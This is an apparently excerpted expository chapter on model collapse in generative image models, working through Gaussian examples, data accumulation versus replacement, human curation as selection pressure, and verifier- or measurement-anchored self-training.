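A game engine stores the scene, so developers can compare a model's output with it. Developers who collect images from the web have no stored scene to compare them with, and some of those images came from earlier models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez et al., 2024) reports finding images from several older generators in LAION-5B, a huge web collection that developers have used to train Stable Diffusion. Some developers also train on model outputs deliberately, for example because real medical scans are scarce or private. If NVIDIA distilled DLSS 5 from larger models, as TechSpot reports, it also did one round of training on model outputs.

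Many generative models learn by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the distribution p that maximises the average of log p(x) over the training images x. If those images come from an earlier model with distribution p_old, the maximum is at p = p_old. The best possible new model is therefore a copy of the old one, and the objective no longer refers to the real scene.

The same thing happens if a developer runs an old enlarging network on real small photographs and uses the results as targets. The loss is then

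‖new output − old output‖²

If a new network were trained to match the outputs of the network that turned a 4 into a 9 in the tests by Iagaru and colleagues, its loss on that digit would be zero if it drew the same 9 and higher if it correctly drew the 4.

A model trained on its predecessor's images copies that model imperfectly, partly because it learns from a limited number of images. The next model then learns the resulting errors as if they were features of real scenes. If each copy were perfect, it would be no worse than the original.

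### The shrinking Gaussian

Suppose each scene is a single number from a normal distribution with variance 1. We draw 100 samples, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 samples from that, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so each fit is too narrow on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/100:

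expected variance after t rounds = 0.99ᵗ

After 100 rounds, about 37% of the variance is left on average. The median is lower, about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1 in every round, but Alemohammad and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors nearly always shrinks. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value.

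The mean also wanders, since each set of samples is centred slightly off the previous mean. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that with the corrected formula, the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the wandering mean causes this growth, not the vanishing variance, although people tend to call both model collapse.

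Rare content can disappear much sooner. If one scan in 1,000 shows a certain lesion and each round trains on 1,000 images, the next training set has a 37% chance of not containing the lesion. A model that fits this set exactly gives the lesion a probability of zero, so it cannot reappear in later rounds. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance. In their simplest case, where every image belongs to one of a fixed set of kinds, the loop always ends with only one kind. The chance of ending on any particular kind equals its original share, so the lesion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the only kind left and otherwise disappears.

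### Three loops

Alemohammad and colleagues tested this on images. Their main experiments used a GAN trained on 70,000 photographs of faces and a diffusion model trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. They retrained each model from scratch in every round, with three different mixtures of data:

| Loop | Training images after the first round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Outputs of the previous model | Realism (FID) and variety got worse within five rounds |
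| Synthetic augmentation | Outputs plus the original real images | The same decline, but slower |
| Fresh data | Outputs plus new real images | Settled at a level that did not depend on the first model |

In the fully synthetic loop, a faint cross-hatched pattern in the first model's faces became stronger every round. By the tenth round, the digits were illegible.

Developers often reduce such faults by sampling from near the centre of a model's distribution, where images look cleaner but vary less. This kept the digits legible, but by the tenth round the model was producing little more than one version of each digit. In the Gaussian example, a sampling setting of 0.7 multiplies the variance by 0.7 each round, which leaves 17% of the original variance after five rounds, even with unlimited samples.

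When training also included fresh real images, a modest number of model outputs sometimes helped, because they carried information from the real images used to train earlier models. In Gaussian simulations, too many outputs did harm, and the safe number was lower when they came from near the centre of the distribution. Labelling outputs so that developers can exclude them would help, but Alemohammad and colleagues warn that a hidden watermark is itself an artefact, which repeated training on outputs could amplify.

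In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by the previous round's model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text each round, performance declined only slightly. They still concluded that indiscriminate training on outputs causes "irreversible defects", which got most of the public attention.

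### Keeping the real images

In most of these experiments, each round's outputs replaced the previous round's. On the web, new images mostly join the old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two arrangements in linear regression, where the error has an exact formula. If c is the error of the first model, which learned from real data, then after n rounds

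error with replacement = c · n

error with accumulation = c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When data accumulate, the outputs added in round i make up only 1/i of the training set, so their noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 1.63 times the original if data accumulate, and 100 times the original if each round's outputs replace the earlier data.

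The Gaussian example behaves in the same way. If the original 100 samples and all later ones stay in the pool, the expected variance in round i is multiplied by 1 − 1/(100i²) instead of 0.99. Over infinitely many rounds, 98% of the variance remains, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that if each round instead uses a growing set made up only of the latest model's outputs, with no real data, the error still grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

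The results on images were less reassuring. The researchers trained variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator, on 200,000 celebrity faces. When generated images replaced the earlier training data, the models ended up producing nearly the same face every time. When generated images were added to the earlier data, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and the faces still varied in major ways such as gender. But the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. A bound on the average error therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will preserve details the police might need to identify someone.

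### The dispute since then

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers on the subject. Some count any increase in error as collapse, while others count only error that grows indefinitely. In one experiment with faces, Alemohammad and colleagues kept the real images and all earlier outputs in the training set, and FID doubled by the fifth round before levelling off. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data this way avoids it.

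*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating the problem from preventing it. A method mitigates the problem if performance levels off below that of the first model, and prevents it if later models are at least as good as the first. By this standard, accumulation in linear regression is mitigation, since the error ends up 64% higher than the first model's.

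Work from 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) retrained diffusion models only on the previous round's images. On photographs from a small part of ImageNet, the outputs lost most of their recognisable objects within five rounds and turned into textures and blobs of colour. Handwritten digits stayed legible but became repetitive. These experiments confirm that replacing real images with generated ones damages modern generators too, and that varied scenes deteriorate first. They don't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because Vats and colleagues did not let real images accumulate.

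Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. The second claim seems too strong outside a closed loop. Training a collapsed model on its own outputs can't restore what it has lost, but a developer who still has the real images can train a new model. Ott (2025) is more careful in *Context Collapse*, writing that in simple mathematical cases collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or developers retain them.

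Models are also trained on one another's outputs. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analysed networks of models, each trained on its own real data and a share of the others' outputs, in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*. They found that such a network settles near an equilibrium if the synthetic share is small enough, but that the models become more alike. Suppose a children's hospital and an adult hospital each train a model, and some feature of the brain averages 0 in children and 10 in adults. If half of each training set is real and the other half comes equally from the two models, the models' averages for that feature settle at 2.5 and 7.5. Neither model has collapsed, but each has the wrong prior for its own hospital's patients.

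Neon, by Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2026), makes use of the damage that self-training causes. It trains a generator on its own outputs, then moves the weights in the opposite direction, away from the faults that self-training exaggerates. *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?* (2026) discusses when to do this. Neon improves image generation in general, which is not the same as recovering a particular scene.

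The evidence is strong that repeatedly training image models only on their own outputs ruins them, and that keeping the real data prevents the worst of the damage. Schaeffer and colleagues think the public alarm is overblown, but they agree that the threat to rare content is real. This threat matters most for faithfulness, because lesions and unusual faces are rare.

### Selection as fitness

People choose which outputs to upload. The image generator Midjourney has typically offered four versions of each picture, and the data set JourneyDB contains the ones that users chose to enlarge. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when the next model trains on images chosen this way.

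They assume that each image x has a reward r(x), and that a person who sees K images chooses each one with a probability proportional to e^r(x). If K is very large and the next model learns the chosen images perfectly, then

p_next(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r]

This is how natural selection works in a simple population, where a variant's share in the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. Here an image's fitness is e to the power of its reward, and the formula has no term for whether the image is faithful to the real scene.

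Suppose a model's outputs are half invented sharpness, with a reward of 1, and half honest blur, with a reward of 0. The share of invented sharpness then grows as follows:

| Round | Choice of 2 | Choice of 4 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 68% | 73% |
| 3 | 82% | 91% | 95% |
| 5 | 93% | 98% | 99.3% |

After t rounds of people choosing among very many options, the result is exactly what a developer would get by fine-tuning on the same reward with a penalty of β = 1/t for leaving the original model. This happens even though nobody in this example trained a reward model or meant to reward invention. In the earlier licence-plate example, β = 0.25 made the program print an 8 for 95% of smudged plates, and four rounds of people choosing the crisper digit would have the same effect.

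Ferbach and colleagues proved that if the loop uses only chosen images, the average of e^r keeps rising until nearly all the outputs have the highest reward available. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and the program kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model generated almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it picked, the ten classes still became unequal because some are easier to recognise than others, so selecting for clear pictures can also favour certain subjects.

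Mixing in reference images limits the drift. In the sharpness example, suppose two thirds of each training set keeps the original even split and one third is chosen from the latest outputs. Invented sharpness then levels off at about 60%, even with very many options to choose from. Ferbach and colleagues saw similar stability on CIFAR-10 with the same proportions, although the reward still rose somewhat.

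This protection depends on who makes the choices. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers manipulated the choices to push the model away from people's preferences, and adding a limited amount of real data did not stop them. People's preferences can also change along with the outputs they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models this and identifies drifting preferences and a loss of variety as risks. If people get used to over-sharpened photographs, they may start to see accurate ones as faulty.

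### From a drifted prior to a wrong picture

Collapse is a property of a model's output distribution, while faithfulness concerns a single scene, so a model can be unfaithful without collapsing. If it enlarged each person's photograph into someone else's face, its outputs could still be perfectly varied, and FID would not detect the swap, as in the shuffling test. A collapsed model can also stay faithful if the measurement is informative enough to outweigh its prior.

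By Bayes' rule, a prior that has lost variance pulls the output closer to the typical scene. Suppose the Gaussian's variance has fallen from 1 to 0.37 while its mean has stayed at 0. A camera with a noise variance of 1 measures an unusual scene whose true value is 2, and the reading happens to be exactly 2. The posterior mean is 1 with the original prior but 0.54 with the shrunken one. With a noise variance of 0.01, the posterior means are 1.98 and 1.95, so the collapse would be hard to notice.

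Selection has the same effect on a preferred detail. Suppose a blurred wall could be brick or plain plaster, and people prefer the brick texture by one unit of reward. Five rounds of selection raise the prior probability of brick from 50% to 99.3%. If a photograph of a plaster wall is ten times as probable for plaster as for brick, the original model would draw bricks 9% of the time, while the model trained through those five rounds would draw them 94% of the time, with the same forward model and the same photograph.

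Measurement consistency may not reveal that the network's prior is drifting. Developers who train on generated images usually shrink them to make the matching small photographs, so every training pair is consistent and the network can still learn the forward model perfectly.

### Self-training with an anchor

Training on outputs can still work if something outside the model ties each round to real scenes. A hospital may have thousands of incomplete scans and no complete ones, for example, and still want to learn a prior. One approach is expectation maximisation:

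1. Start with a rough prior.
2. For each real measurement, draw a scene from the posterior under that prior.
3. Fit a new prior to all of these scenes.
4. Repeat with the new prior.

The model trains on its own outputs in every round, but each output has to fit a real measurement. In the Gaussian example with a noise variance of 1, real measurements have a variance of 2. If the current prior has mean 0 and variance v, the new one has

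v_new = 2k² + k, where k = v / (v + 1)

With plenty of measurements, the variance rises from the collapsed value of 0.37 to 0.41 after one round and 0.86 after ten, approaching the true value of 1. The same loop that caused the collapse now corrects it, because the real measurements vary more than the collapsed model predicts. If the prior is too wide, its variance shrinks towards 1 in the same way.

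The repair can correct errors only in what was measured. If every camera records only the average of two pixels, as in the earlier example, an error in the prior for the difference between them can remain after every round. To correct it, some cameras would have to record something else, such as the left pixel alone. In MRI, the scanner would have to skip different waves for different patients.

A verifier, which accepts or rejects outputs before they enter the training set, is another kind of anchor. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* cites work by Feng and colleagues (2024) as an example of bringing outside information into the loop this way. According to the title of that work, as listed in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026), scaling up with synthesised data "requires verification".

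Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Among the accepted outputs, 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or 87%, are right. If the next model reproduces that mixture, a second round raises the share to 97%. The same arithmetic applies when people choose pictures, with the acceptance rate as the fitness. The share rises because the verifier accepts right outputs 4.5 times as often as wrong ones. A verifier that judged only whether an image looks real might accept both equally often, which would leave the share at 60%.

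Repeated selection can also make the mistakes that a verifier misses more common. Suppose there is one convincing mistake for every 12 right outputs, and the verifier accepts such mistakes 95% of the time, slightly more often than it accepts right outputs. After 20 rounds, there is one mistake for every four right outputs. A verifier should therefore use evidence that the generator didn't have, such as a second scan of the same patient, and developers should keep checking it against new scenes. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) analyses a related approach in which a person, or a program containing expert knowledge, corrects the outputs instead of rejecting them.

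Many video models generate each frame from the frames before it. In ordinary training those earlier frames are real, but in use the model continues from frames it made itself, and small errors build up. If a model makes every frame 2% brighter than the last, the error in a single frame is almost invisible, but after 50 frames the picture is 2.7 times as bright. Developers can address this by training the model on its own outputs. They have it generate a long sequence, called a rollout, and compute the loss on that sequence.

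Training on a rollout doesn't cause collapse by itself, because the model's frames serve as inputs and not as targets. If the frames have brightened by the 50th, comparing that frame with the real 50th frame produces a large error, which training corrects. This works well when measurements keep the rollout close to the recording, as in sharpening an existing video, or when a game engine renders the target frames. But if a model continues a street scene freely and a car turns left where the real one turned right, no true frame exists for what follows. Developers then have to reward frames that resemble real video in general, so a car that was never there can score well if it moves realistically.
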